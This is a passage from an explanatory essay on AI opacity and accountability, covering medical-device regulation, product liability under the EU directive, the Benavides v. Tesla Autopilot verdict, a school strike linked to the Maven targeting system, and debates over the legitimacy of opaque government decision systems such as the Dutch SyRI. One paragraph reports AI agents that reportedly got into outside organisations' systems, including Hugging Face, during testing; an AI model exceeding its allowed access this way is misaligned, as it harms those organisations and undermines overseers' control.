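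The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, does not require companies to explain how a network reached its output. For riskier devices, companies must submit evidence that provides reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. For most AI devices, they use an easier route and show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Because software changes often, the agency issued final guidance in December 2024 that lets a company submit a plan for future changes with its application. If the agency accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

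Explanations matter more in deciding which products the agency reviews. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. American law treats a doctor's ability to check the reasons as a partial substitute for the regulator's ability to check the results. Ghassemi and colleagues' warning is especially relevant here, because a convincing but misleading explanation could exempt a product from the testing that would expose it.

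### Acceptable to whom, and on whose evidence

All these methods require someone to decide first what counts as safe. Katz and colleagues tested the property that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. It failed in 35 networks. The failures were later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. That judgement may well be right, but it concerns how an aircraft should behave, which a proof cannot settle.

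Kalra and Paddock's formula also needs a target. The average human driver is a convenient choice, but that average includes drunk and exhausted people, and there is no mathematical reason why a machine should only have to match them. A regulator might also accept 90% confidence, which cuts the required distance to 211 million miles, or insist on 99%, which raises it to 422 million. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman (2025) objects that an average rate leaves out much of what people care about, including negligent driving and the transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose a fleet halved deaths overall but killed more cyclists. Engineers could measure both effects precisely, but those measurements would not determine whether cyclists should have to accept the added risk.

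Companies make some of these choices themselves. The EU's 2026 amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, narrow what counts as a safety component, on which the strictest duties often depend. An AI system now has a safety function if its purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Professionals who work with the systems may disagree. In an EASA survey reported in Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*, about two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one proposed use of AI.

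The public can assess such choices only if it can see the evidence behind them. EASA encourages authorities to work out what documents, test results and audit access they need, but this would inform the authorities rather than passengers. American medical devices come with public summaries, but these can contain little detail. Eric Wu and colleagues reviewed the summaries for 130 AI devices in 2021 and found that 93 did not report testing at more than one site. The FDA may have seen more evidence than it published, but patients and independent researchers could not have learned from those summaries whether a device might repeat the COVID networks' mistake. Releasing the test results would help them far more than releasing the weights, and would require changing the disclosure rules rather than improving the network.

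These methods could also help outside safety. If a legislature decided that a higher income must never count against a borrower, a program like Reluplex would show almost instantly that the loan network breaks this rule, and the law could require a lender to repair its model before using it. But failures are easier to identify in aviation and road safety than in lending. Everyone agrees that a collision is a failure, and investigators can count collisions afterwards. When a bank refuses someone who would have repaid, its records never show the mistake, because it never made the loan.

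## Proving fault when nobody can say why the system acted, 2018 to 2026

A person injured in a collision cannot win compensation just by showing that it happened. Opacity can make it much harder to prove that someone was at fault or sold a defective product, and that this caused the harm, although it does not make the injury itself harder to prove. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* distinguishes three kinds of claim.

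| Kind of claim | What the victim must prove besides the harm | Where opacity causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | someone was careless or intended the harm, and this caused it | the defendant may not have been able to foresee what the network would do |
| Defective product | the product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and this caused the harm | experts may be unable to say what went wrong inside the system |
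| Strict liability for a risky activity | the risk of that activity caused the harm | the victim is mostly spared, but an operator who pays and then sues the supplier may have to prove a fault or defect |

### Bathaee on intent and causation

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argued that intent and causation, two of the most common ideas in American law, stop working when a black box makes the decision. Lawyers find out what people intended by cross-examining them and reading their emails and memos. A neural network provides no such evidence, and if its owners could not predict its decisions, their emails reveal little about why it acted.

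Market manipulation is one of Bathaee's examples. A claimant must show that a trader meant to influence a price. If a firm tells a network to make money and the network learns to do so by influencing prices, it is possible that nobody at the firm intended that. Other rules depend on a person's reasons. A monopolist that refuses to deal with a rival can defend itself by giving a valid business reason, but if a black box made the decision, the court has no reasons to examine. People who challenge a neutral-looking government policy as discriminatory under the US Constitution must prove discriminatory intent, so opacity may defeat their case at the outset.

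Causation raises a similar problem. Courts limit liability for carelessness to harm that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen. Bathaee concluded that victims cannot prove the harm was foreseeable if the network's creators did not know what it would do.

The argument is strong for intent but weaker for foresight. According to the textbook that Bathaee cites, a defendant must have been able to foresee the *kind* of harm, which is much easier than foreseeing a particular decision. Uber's engineers could not have predicted the specific errors their test car made in Tempe, but anyone could foresee that it would sometimes misjudge what was in the road. Foresight is harder to prove for systems with no fixed purpose, which may cause kinds of harm that nobody has thought of.

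Bathaee rejected both minimum transparency standards and strict liability. He argued that transparency standards might amount to a ban on the most powerful systems, and that the cost of complying would favour large companies. Strict liability, in his view, would not make companies more careful, because they cannot take precautions against what they cannot foresee. His objection to strict liability seems wrong for most physical products. He gives buying insurance as an example of what strict liability encourages, and insurers can set a price from how often cars crash without knowing why each crash happened. They would struggle only with products too new to have accident data.

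Bathaee preferred a sliding scale. When a system only advises a person, courts would mostly apply the existing tests to that person. When it acts alone, victims would have less to prove, and liability would depend on how transparent the system was, what limits its owners had set and how closely they had watched it. The limits and the monitoring appear in ordinary company records.

### Three accidents and an expert with the logs

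*Liability regimes in the age of AI* works through three hypothetical accidents. It assumes that the defendant cooperates and hands over its documents, training data and logs, so secrecy is not an obstacle and the only difficulty left is understanding the system.

In one case a street-cleaning robot hits a colourful baby stroller parked in front of an advertising banner with similar colours. The victim's expert finds no stroller in the robot's list of detected objects. The raw sensor data look normal, so nobody had jammed the sensors. The expert can therefore show that the robot failed to detect the stroller and drove on. But the stroller might have rolled towards the robot because nobody had put its brake on, and the manufacturer might show that the same robot would have stopped in slightly different light.

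The failure could also have several human causes. An update may have made the robot ignore uncertain detections, because earlier versions kept avoiding obstacles that weren't there and left streets dirty. The supplier may have failed to issue a correction, or the city may have failed to install it.

In another case, a delivery drone lands on a child running towards it. If the drone records what it detects and what it plans to do, the expert can tell whether it missed the child or detected the child and failed to abort the landing. If a single network converts camera and sensor signals directly into rotor speeds, there may be no readable steps in between. In the last case, a classroom robot for autistic children keeps learning after delivery. It might strike a child, or another child might become dependent on it. The manufacturer could say it had no way to foresee what the robot would learn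 from its pupils.

The researchers concluded that lawmakers should lighten the victim's burden. They had deliberately chosen hard cases, excluding, for example, self-driving cars because motor insurance would cover them. They also looked for a clear causal link between a specific input and the harmful output, which engineers can often test for without understanding the network. Engineers could replay the robot's recording through the same software with the stroller recoloured. If the robot then detects the stroller, the colours explain the failure. The same test works on the drone's single network. It requires the sensor recording and the exact version of the software, so for the classroom robot, someone must have saved the version running that day.

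A replay would not settle whether the robot was defective, since a court must still decide how well the public can expect a cleaning robot to detect obstacles. The manufacturer's point about the light could even help the victim, because a robot that detects strollers only in some kinds of light may well be less safe than people are entitled to expect.

### The EU's answer

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies only to products that reach the market or enter service from that date. No court has used it yet, and people injured by older products must rely on the old rules.

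The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product. Under the preamble to the adopted text, this includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud, and their providers count as manufacturers. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. It also remains liable for a defect that arose after the sale if the defect came from software still under its control. These rules cover much of the classroom robot's case.

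If a victim's claim is plausible, a court can also order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form, even if the defendant has to compile new documents to do so. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. If proof is still too difficult, the court can presume some of what the victim would normally have to prove.

Suppose a self-driving car sold in January 2027 hits a cyclist at dusk and breaks the cyclist's leg. A single network controls the steering and brakes, and nobody can say why it did not brake. The cyclist brings a police report and hospital records, and the court orders the manufacturer to disclose the car's recordings and its test results.

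| What happens next | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | the car was defective |
| the car lacks a log that safety law requires | the car was defective |
| the recording shows the car speeding up towards a cyclist in plain view | the car was defective, because it obviously malfunctioned |
| tests show that the software often misses cyclists at dusk, but no expert can tell whether it did so here | a defect, causation or both, if the cyclist shows that they are likely and proving them would be excessively difficult |

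Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause that kind of harm. The last row of the table deals with complexity. The European Union lists machine learning among the factors that can make proof excessively difficult. The cyclist must argue that proof is too difficult, but does not have to prove that difficulty or explain how the AI system works.

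The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose the recording shows that the car was travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when the cyclist came out from behind a van 8 metres ahead. Braking at 8 m/s², a car needs 13.9² / (2 × 8) ≈ 12 metres to stop, so even instant braking would not have prevented the collision. The cyclist could reply that braking would have cut the speed at impact to about 29 km/h and might have saved the leg. Both sides can make their arguments from the recording and basic physics, without knowing why the network acted as it did.

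Opacity could still protect the manufacturer in one way. A company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the company controlled the product. It might argue that nobody could have found a fault among a billion weights. That argument should fail whenever testing would have exposed the fault, because people can discover a defect without explaining it, as the COVID networks showed. The argument might succeed for a rare combination of circumstances that no reasonable test would have covered. In 2019, an expert group advised the European Commission to exclude this defence for systems that keep learning. The European Union kept it but lets member states restrict it.

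The cyclist also needs some evidence that a defect is likely, and national courts will decide how much. A victim whose expert finds nothing suspicious in the manufacturer's tests could still lose.

### Victims and losses left out

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive, and only for some kinds of harm. The cyclist can claim for the leg, lost wages and the damaged bicycle. A laptop used both at home and at work is covered, but the work files on it are not. If the cyclist's employer loses a contract because of the accident, the employer cannot claim for that loss. Psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it in the course of business.

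Discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves give anyone a claim under the directive. An applicant whom the six-weight loan network refuses because of a pay rise cannot claim under it, although the fault is plain from the algebra. The applicant would need another law, such as one that bans discrimination or gives a right to an explanation. Liability under the directive also falls on manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain, so if a city runs a well-made robot carelessly, the victim must usually sue under national fault rules, without the new presumptions.

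The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have filled part of this gap. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems in fault claims and, under certain conditions, presume a link between the defendant's fault and what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

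The argument resumed in 2026 after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly got into the systems of outside organisations during testing, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the European Parliament on 22 October, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a law that also covers the testing and development of AI, and said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had taken a similar position at a summit in Dublin the week before. Axel Voss, another member of Parliament, was among those who saw gaps in the law.

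Kokalari and Virkkunen's position is hard to accept on compensation, because the AI Act lets officials demand information from companies and fine them but does not compensate anyone who has been harmed. Van Sparrentak's comparison works for physical injuries, though the Product Liability Directive already treats software much like a charger in those cases. Hugging Face is a company, so the directive does not help it, and agents still under test may not count as on the market. A complete explanation of why the agents broke in would not change either of these points.

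### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot controls a car's speed and steering but requires the driver to watch the road. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and severely injured Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with the victims. Tesla argued that he was entirely to blame.

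Judge Beth Bloom let a jury decide whether Autopilot had either of two design defects, as Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains. Drivers could switch it on on roads it was not designed for, including the two-lane road where the crash happened, although the instructions warned against this. It also arguably did too little to keep drivers attentive. If McGee ignored its warnings, Autopilot gave him a "strikeout" and turned itself off, but he could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive. He had received 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. An expert for the victims said that a longer wait after a strikeout would have prevented the crash.

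Both alleged defects concern decisions by Tesla's staff about when Autopilot should be available. Jurors could judge those decisions without knowing how a neural network recognises a truck.

For years, the victims' lawyers could not find out what the car had detected. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes how the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla within moments of the crash and marked its own copy for deletion. Two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted. Tesla said it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 the lawyers got the computers back from the police and hired a hacker, who within minutes found the missing data in a copy of the Autopilot unit's contents, along with proof that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then said in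 court that the data had been on its servers all along.

The recovered data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and had planned a path straight through the parked truck. At 62 mph, it would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer said the video proved that McGee could have reacted if he had been watching, while the victims' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. Neither side had to explain why the network had planned that path.

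In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $243 million against it: $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million in compensation to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. Nobody can be sure how much the missing data affected the jurors. After the trial, Tesla called the dispute over the data irrelevant, but a person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that it had probably had a significant effect. Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered it to repay the cost of recovering them. Under the new EU rules, if Tesla had failed to disclose relevant evidence it held, the court would have presumed a defect, and the victims would not have had to show that the failure was deliberate.

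The victims also had a stronger claim because they were bystanders. In most American states, a driver as much at fault as McGee would have collected nothing from Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. A European court could likewise reduce or refuse a careless driver's claim. But it could not reduce a bystander's claim against the manufacturer on the ground that a third party, here the driver, had also been careless.

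Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Business groups filed a brief there on 9 July, objecting to the punitive damages and to any duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes. That limit would reduce them to about $128 million. The appeal is about how much safety the law can require of a manufacturer and how severely it can punish one, and a better understanding of the network would not help the judges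 decide either question.

### The school in Minab

A court can force a carmaker to hand over its data, but outsiders have much less power to learn how an army chose a target. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

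Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and outsiders cannot judge Palantir's claim without them.

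Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026). A record of what Maven's users asked Claude, and what it replied, would show whether it had anything to do with the school. Amodei's inability to answer therefore did not come from Claude's opacity, though the model is far too large for anyone to follow its computation.

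If the officials are right about outdated intelligence, investigators also need to know when someone last checked the information about the building, who received the warnings and what the person who approved the strike saw. Even a model whose workings people could read would have passed on an old mistake in its data. Claude's internal workings would matter if the records showed that it had received up-to-date information about the school and recommended the strike anyway.

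## Opaque systems in the hands of the state, 2016 to 2026

Accident victims want compensation for harm they have already suffered. Critics of opaque systems in government make a complaint that applies even when the system is right and nobody has lost anything. A public body that can stop people's benefits, tax them or detain them needs a right to do so, which political philosophers call legitimacy. The critics argue that it loses this right when it decides by a method that nobody can follow. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

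1. Public bodies may use power over people only for reasons that those people can find out and assess.
2. Some learned systems produce decisions without giving any such reasons.
3. Public bodies that decide with these systems therefore lack legitimacy, even when the decisions are accurate.

Suppose a city borrows the bank's loan network to decide which households may pay their local tax late. A household with income 0.7 and debt 0.8 could learn that its score was calculated as 3 − i − 4d, complain that the formula punishes a pay rise, and vote against the councillors who kept it. If the city switches to the billion-weight version, the household can still vote, but it can't tell what it would be voting against. Unlike a refused borrower, who can try another bank, the household has no other city to apply to.

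### What the state has to explain, and to whom

*The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) gave one of the best-known versions of the argument. Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean government organised around algorithms, and adapts the philosopher David Estlund's argument against rule by experts. On that argument, citizens may reasonably refuse to be ruled by a small group whose reasons they cannot follow, even if the group reliably knows best. Danaher thinks the same is true of algorithms, because legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.

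Danaher argues that citizens need to know more about a tax-audit program than that it picks out the people most likely to be evading tax. They need to be able to examine the factors that make it work, though not every detail. Leaving an official in charge does not solve the problem, because an official who can't understand a recommendation is poorly placed to question it. Danaher compares this to Amazon warehouses where an algorithm puts each product wherever there is space. The workers know why the system exists, but they cannot find anything without its directions.

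Danaher thinks such systems could catch tax evaders whom understaffed agencies miss, and might be less biased than officials. Danaher is pessimistic because rejecting them would give up these benefits, while accepting them would mean governing in ways that people don't understand. But this demand for understanding is imprecise. Few citizens could explain how their government forecasts floods or calculates pensions, and most people don't think that makes flood warnings illegitimate. Other writers are more specific about who must understand what.

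The political theorists Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari use "publicity" to mean the requirement that an official decision rest on reasons connecting the law with the facts of the case, and that the people concerned have access to those reasons. The police may fine a driver because they measured the car's speed, but not because the driver owns a sports car and sports-car owners tend to speed. A risk score can be uncomfortably similar to the sports-car fine, because it measures how closely someone resembles people in past records.

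Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 benefit claimants are cheating, and a model flags 90% of them and 5% of the honest claimants. It flags 900 cheats and 4,950 honest people, so about 85% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. A flag is a sensible reason to look at a file, but an official who treats it as proof of fraud will usually be wrong.

Beckman and colleagues would allow machine learning in government, with limits. They do not object to automating steps that officials never had to explain, such as matching a driver's face to a licence. For other uses they set two conditions: the government must decide openly, and for stated reasons, to adopt the system, and the bodies that hear appeals must not use such systems.

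Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from what individuals need to look after their own interests. In Kafka's *The Trial*, the state arrests and finally executes Josef K. without telling him the charge. He has no say in the rules, cannot adjust his behaviour to them, and cannot get a mistake corrected. Vredenburgh calls the three abilities he lacks informed self-advocacy, and argues that people need them in any hierarchical institution, public or private, that they can't avoid.

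Evidence that something went wrong is often not enough to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm, an American who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for and got none. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants would not have known what to make of "red", which is why Vredenburgh wants decision-makers to give both the rule they used and their reasons for it.

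Vredenburgh would accept a general description of a network's rules instead of its inner workings, if necessary obtained by fitting a simpler model to the complex one. Independent experts should also help people free of charge. The simpler model is the weak point of this proposal, for the reasons Rudin gave, and a formula like LIME's can even get the effect of a pay rise backwards. According to MINT's summary, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg's *No right to an explanation* (2025) objects more broadly that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

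People sometimes need only a general description of a system to see what is wrong with it. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread people's yearly income evenly over the year and demanded money back if the result did not fit the benefits they had received. Someone who earned A$2,600 a fortnight for ten fortnights and then lost the job would have a yearly income of A$26,000. That averages A$1,000 for each of 26 fortnights, including the 16 in which this person earned nothing and properly claimed benefits. Anyone who heard the rule could see the mistake. The government pursued hundreds of thousands of people before conceding in 2019 that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt.

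In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) also discusses Robodebt, but thinks governments owe explanations mainly to the political community. If an agency reaches the right result by a procedure it had no authority to use, other citizens have a complaint even if the claimant doesn't. Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents at random to fine people for littering and keeps no record of its choice. Because none of them can prove their authority, Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any.

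On this account, a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out which rules a system applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike, and who authorised it. The government does not have to tell everyone everything. An army must explain AI-assisted decisions to the elected representatives of the people it protects, in private if necessary, but not to its enemies. By this standard, the Pentagon owes Congress an account of the strike on the school in Minab. The duty does little for the families there, who are not part of the American political community and would have to rely on some other principle.

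Lazar says that governments can meet this duty without technical explanations of how their models work. But Lazar also compares a community that relies on such models to someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. That person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The comparison implies that a community loses some self-determination when it relies on an opaque system, even a well-documented one.

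These writers ask whether the state has a right to its power. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) asks whether people believe it does, and asks the same of private platforms and model developers. Abiri calls opacity a "legitimacy defect" because people who cannot tell why a system acted will see even its correct decisions as arbitrary. Where nobody can explain each output, Abiri would instead accept an operator publishing stable principles on what the system is for and what it will not do, explaining important decisions in short letters, and offering a predictable review process.

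| Writer | To whom the state owes an explanation | What they must be able to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Danaher | citizens | the factors that make the system work |
| Beckman and colleagues | the person affected and others with a stake | the legal and factual reasons for the decision |
| Vredenburgh | anyone who cannot avoid the institution | the rules, the reasons for them and how to satisfy them |
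| Lazar | the political community, sometimes through its representatives | the rules, the evidence and who authorised the system |
| Abiri | the people whom the system governs | its principles and how to challenge a decision |

Abiri's version is the easiest to put into practice but also the easiest to abuse, since people may accept a decision because of a convincing but false letter. Many such letters would have made Slack's disguised racist model look fair. Only the option of an impartial review, which Abiri also requires, offers much protection against this.

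Danaher's version is the only one in which complexity alone is nearly decisive. The others mostly require records, reasons and procedures, which a government could provide without understanding every weight in a network. Better interpretability research would help there, but would not be enough if only the government's engineers learned the results.

### Whether officials are any easier to understand

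The second premise seems to assume that human officials give their reasons. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think critics overestimate how transparent people are. They quote a researcher who says that much human decision-making depends on the first few seconds and on how much the official likes the applicant, so a well-groomed person has a better chance of a loan than a dishevelled one. Like Søgaard, they point out that people misjudge their own motives, and add that people invent plausible reasons afterwards.

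Zerilli and colleagues conclude that demanding to see inside an algorithm sets a standard no official could meet. They still support some right to an explanation, but think the explanation should resemble the reasons people normally give for their actions, which refer to what someone believed and wanted and usually take a few sentences. A judge, for example, explains a ruling by citing facts and law, and is not expected to describe the brain activity behind it.

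*Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, by Hill, divides that argument into two premises, both of which critics have disputed. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if this is so, the concern that such systems should be more transparent is mistaken.

Lazar responds to the comparison with people by arguing that an institution can explain a decision without knowing what went on in an official's head. It can show the procedure the official followed, the evidence in the file, the reasons given, and whether similar people got similar results. A refused claimant can take that record to an appeal body, which can reverse the decision if the stated reasons are bad. Even if the official's real motive was dislike of the claimant's clothes, the stated reasons still have to justify the decision. When there is only a risk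 score, the appeal body has nothing comparable to examine.

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that some situations call for a higher standard for algorithms than for people. When a machine malfunctions because of a technical detail, an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals won't locate the fault, so investigators need to know how the machine works. They also mention, without pursuing it, that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy against intrusive questions about their minds.

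Scale is another reason. A prejudiced official harms the claimants whose cases they handle, and a claimant may get a better result from another official, but a faulty model used nationwide gives every claimant the same unfair treatment. Lazar makes a related point about COMPAS, the sentencing tool in Loomis. The head of the company that makes COMPAS could influence decisions about defendants in many American jurisdictions by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. No single person could previously have had influence across so many jurisdictions.

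People seem to apply a double standard to transparency. In experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, participants demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. The researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide, as Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society. This explanation doesn't settle whether a government should respond by demanding less transparency from algorithms or more from officials. Vredenburgh, whose argument applies equally to bureaucracies, would demand more from officials.

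The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Zerilli and colleagues, Vredenburgh, and Lazar all want reasons that an ordinary person can use, and none of them thinks a claimant would benefit from a list of weights. They disagree more about whether today's systems meet this standard. Zerilli and colleagues think AI meets it in some respects, but a score with no reasons attached clearly doesn't.

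### How much explanation administrative law requires

Another objection is that the argument's first premise sets a stricter standard than the law does. The American legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, who examined this in 2017 and again in 2019, distinguish between letting the public see everything a government does and requiring the government to give reasons. American administrative law mostly requires reasons, and courts usually defer to agencies on technical questions.

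Coglianese and Lehr therefore think an agency can often satisfy the law by disclosing what its algorithm predicts, what data it uses and how well it performed in tests, without explaining how it combined the data in each case. Test results also matter for due process, because judges deciding how much procedure someone deserves weigh what that person stands to lose, the risk of error and the burden on the government. If tests show that an algorithm makes fewer mistakes than officials do, that counts in its favour.

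This is a plausible reading of American law, and it leaves agencies with real duties. An agency that keeps its data and test results secret fails even this modest standard. In Houston, for example, a judge let teachers proceed with a due process claim against their school district. But meeting a legal minimum does not show that an agency's use of an opaque system is legitimate. Courts may defer to agencies because judges lack technical expertise, but that gives citizens no reason to be satisfied with the legal minimum.

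In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023) argue that something is lost each time an agency relies on a prediction nobody can explain, because giving reasons is part of treating people as agents who can understand and respond to what the state does to them. They accept that greater accuracy may sometimes be worth the loss, so their conclusion is weaker than Danaher's.

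Their argument also covers fewer systems than its title might suggest. It applies when nobody can independently check a prediction at the time they receive it. A face-recognition network may be thoroughly opaque, but an official can compare the two photographs. A program that flags a factory as a probable polluter may show the data and calculations behind its prediction. But nobody can check a 70% chance of reoffending by looking at the defendant. Whether people can verify a prediction seems a better dividing line than whether the software is a neural network.

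Sarid and Ben-Zvi also worry about the cumulative effect of opaque systems. Max Weber described modern bureaucracy as part of a long process in which the world became less mysterious to people. If agencies adopt many inscrutable systems, public life could become mysterious again, even if each system makes government more accurate. Testing this prediction would take many years of surveys on how people experience the state.

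### Whether accuracy and audits can replace reasons

Some people think a government's results should matter more than its reasons, and London's argument about medicine can be extended to support this view. If patients sensibly prefer a treatment that works to one that doctors can explain, benefits claimants might prefer an accurate system to an understandable one.

Lazar answers that medicine has three features that government often lacks. Researchers can run controlled trials, patients have good grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same result. A welfare agency under pressure to save money does not want the same result as a claimant. Some predictions can't be checked. If a judge detains a defendant because of a risk score, nobody will know whether that defendant would have committed a crime if released. Chesterman, in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, adds that courts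 are supposed to assess the individual case, which a good forecast about a large group of similar people does not do.

Lazar also says that a wise and kind dictator is still a dictator. That is a good reply to someone who thinks only accuracy matters, but a weaker objection to a system that a parliament has openly authorised and whose decisions can be appealed to a person. Citizens who vote for such a system and can vote to remove it are not living under a dictatorship, even if they can't follow its calculations.

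*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* challenges Danaher from another direction. It accepts that opacity can make government illegitimate, but only by leading to violations of people's rights. On this view, if opacity stops a claimant from appealing, the wrong is the lost appeal. A government could therefore fix the problem by restoring the appeal while keeping the opaque system. Danaher's argument implies that something would still be missing, though it is hard to say what else a claimant who won a full and fair rehearing would be entitled to.

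Outside auditors might be able to check some of what the public cannot. *Brokerage in the Black Box* argues that documentation, audits and ways to appeal can secure legitimacy even when nobody can understand the model, as happened with medicines. Auditors can count errors and compare groups without examining the model's weights, as ProPublica did with COMPAS.

But an audit helps citizens only if the government lets the auditors in, publishes what they find and acts on it. Auditors also cannot decide what the system's goal should be. In the example of the benefit claimants, an auditor could establish that 4,950 honest people would face an investigation to catch 900 cheats. Whether that is acceptable depends on how unpleasant the investigation is, and on what voters and their representatives think. Such an audit would supply much of what Lazar means by an explanation, so the two positions are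 less opposed than they first appear.

### SyRI, a system that the court could not examine

Two Dutch cases are often cited as warnings about black-box government. In the first, the state used a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication) to look for people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. Under rules from 2014, public bodies could combine 17 categories of personal data, including records of work, taxes, benefits, housing, debts and fines. A risk model then searched the combined data for suspicious patterns, and the authorities could file a risk report on anyone it flagged and keep the report for up to two years. A report could lead to an investigation but did not itself end anyone's benefits.

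The state ran SyRI in a few projects, which concentrated on poorer neighbourhoods in places such as Rotterdam, Eindhoven and Haarlem. It did not individually notify the residents whose data it processed, so most of them had no way of knowing whether SyRI had flagged them. This also makes it hard to say how many people the system affected.

Civil-rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that the state had good reason to fight fraud, but found that the law did not fairly balance that aim against people's privacy, largely because nobody outside the government could see or check how SyRI worked. They also saw a risk of discrimination, since the state used the system only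 in "problem" neighbourhoods. The state did not appeal.

The type of model SyRI used remains uncertain because the state withheld the model. The government said that SyRI compared data using a simple decision tree and did not use deep learning. It refused to publish the model or its risk indicators, arguing that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. It also did not give the judges enough information to test its description of the system. The judges noted that the law allowed more advanced techniques, including self-learning ones.

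If the government was telling the truth, SyRI was far simpler than a neural network, and a statistician with the files could have explained it in an afternoon. The obstacle to explaining it was secrecy. Lazar's answer to the fear that people will game a system is to explain it privately to the public's representatives, and that would have suited this case well. The state could have asked to show the model to the judges or an independent auditor without revealing it to potential fraudsters.

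Even if the state had disclosed SyRI's model, the law would still have intruded on people who were not suspected of anything, by letting the state pool a great deal of information about them. Disclosure would also not have been enough if the model had turned out to be a network with a billion weights, because the judges would then have faced the problem that Danaher describes. The EU's Court of Justice addressed that possibility in 2022, when it ruled out self-learning systems for screening air passengers' data.

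### The childcare benefits scandal

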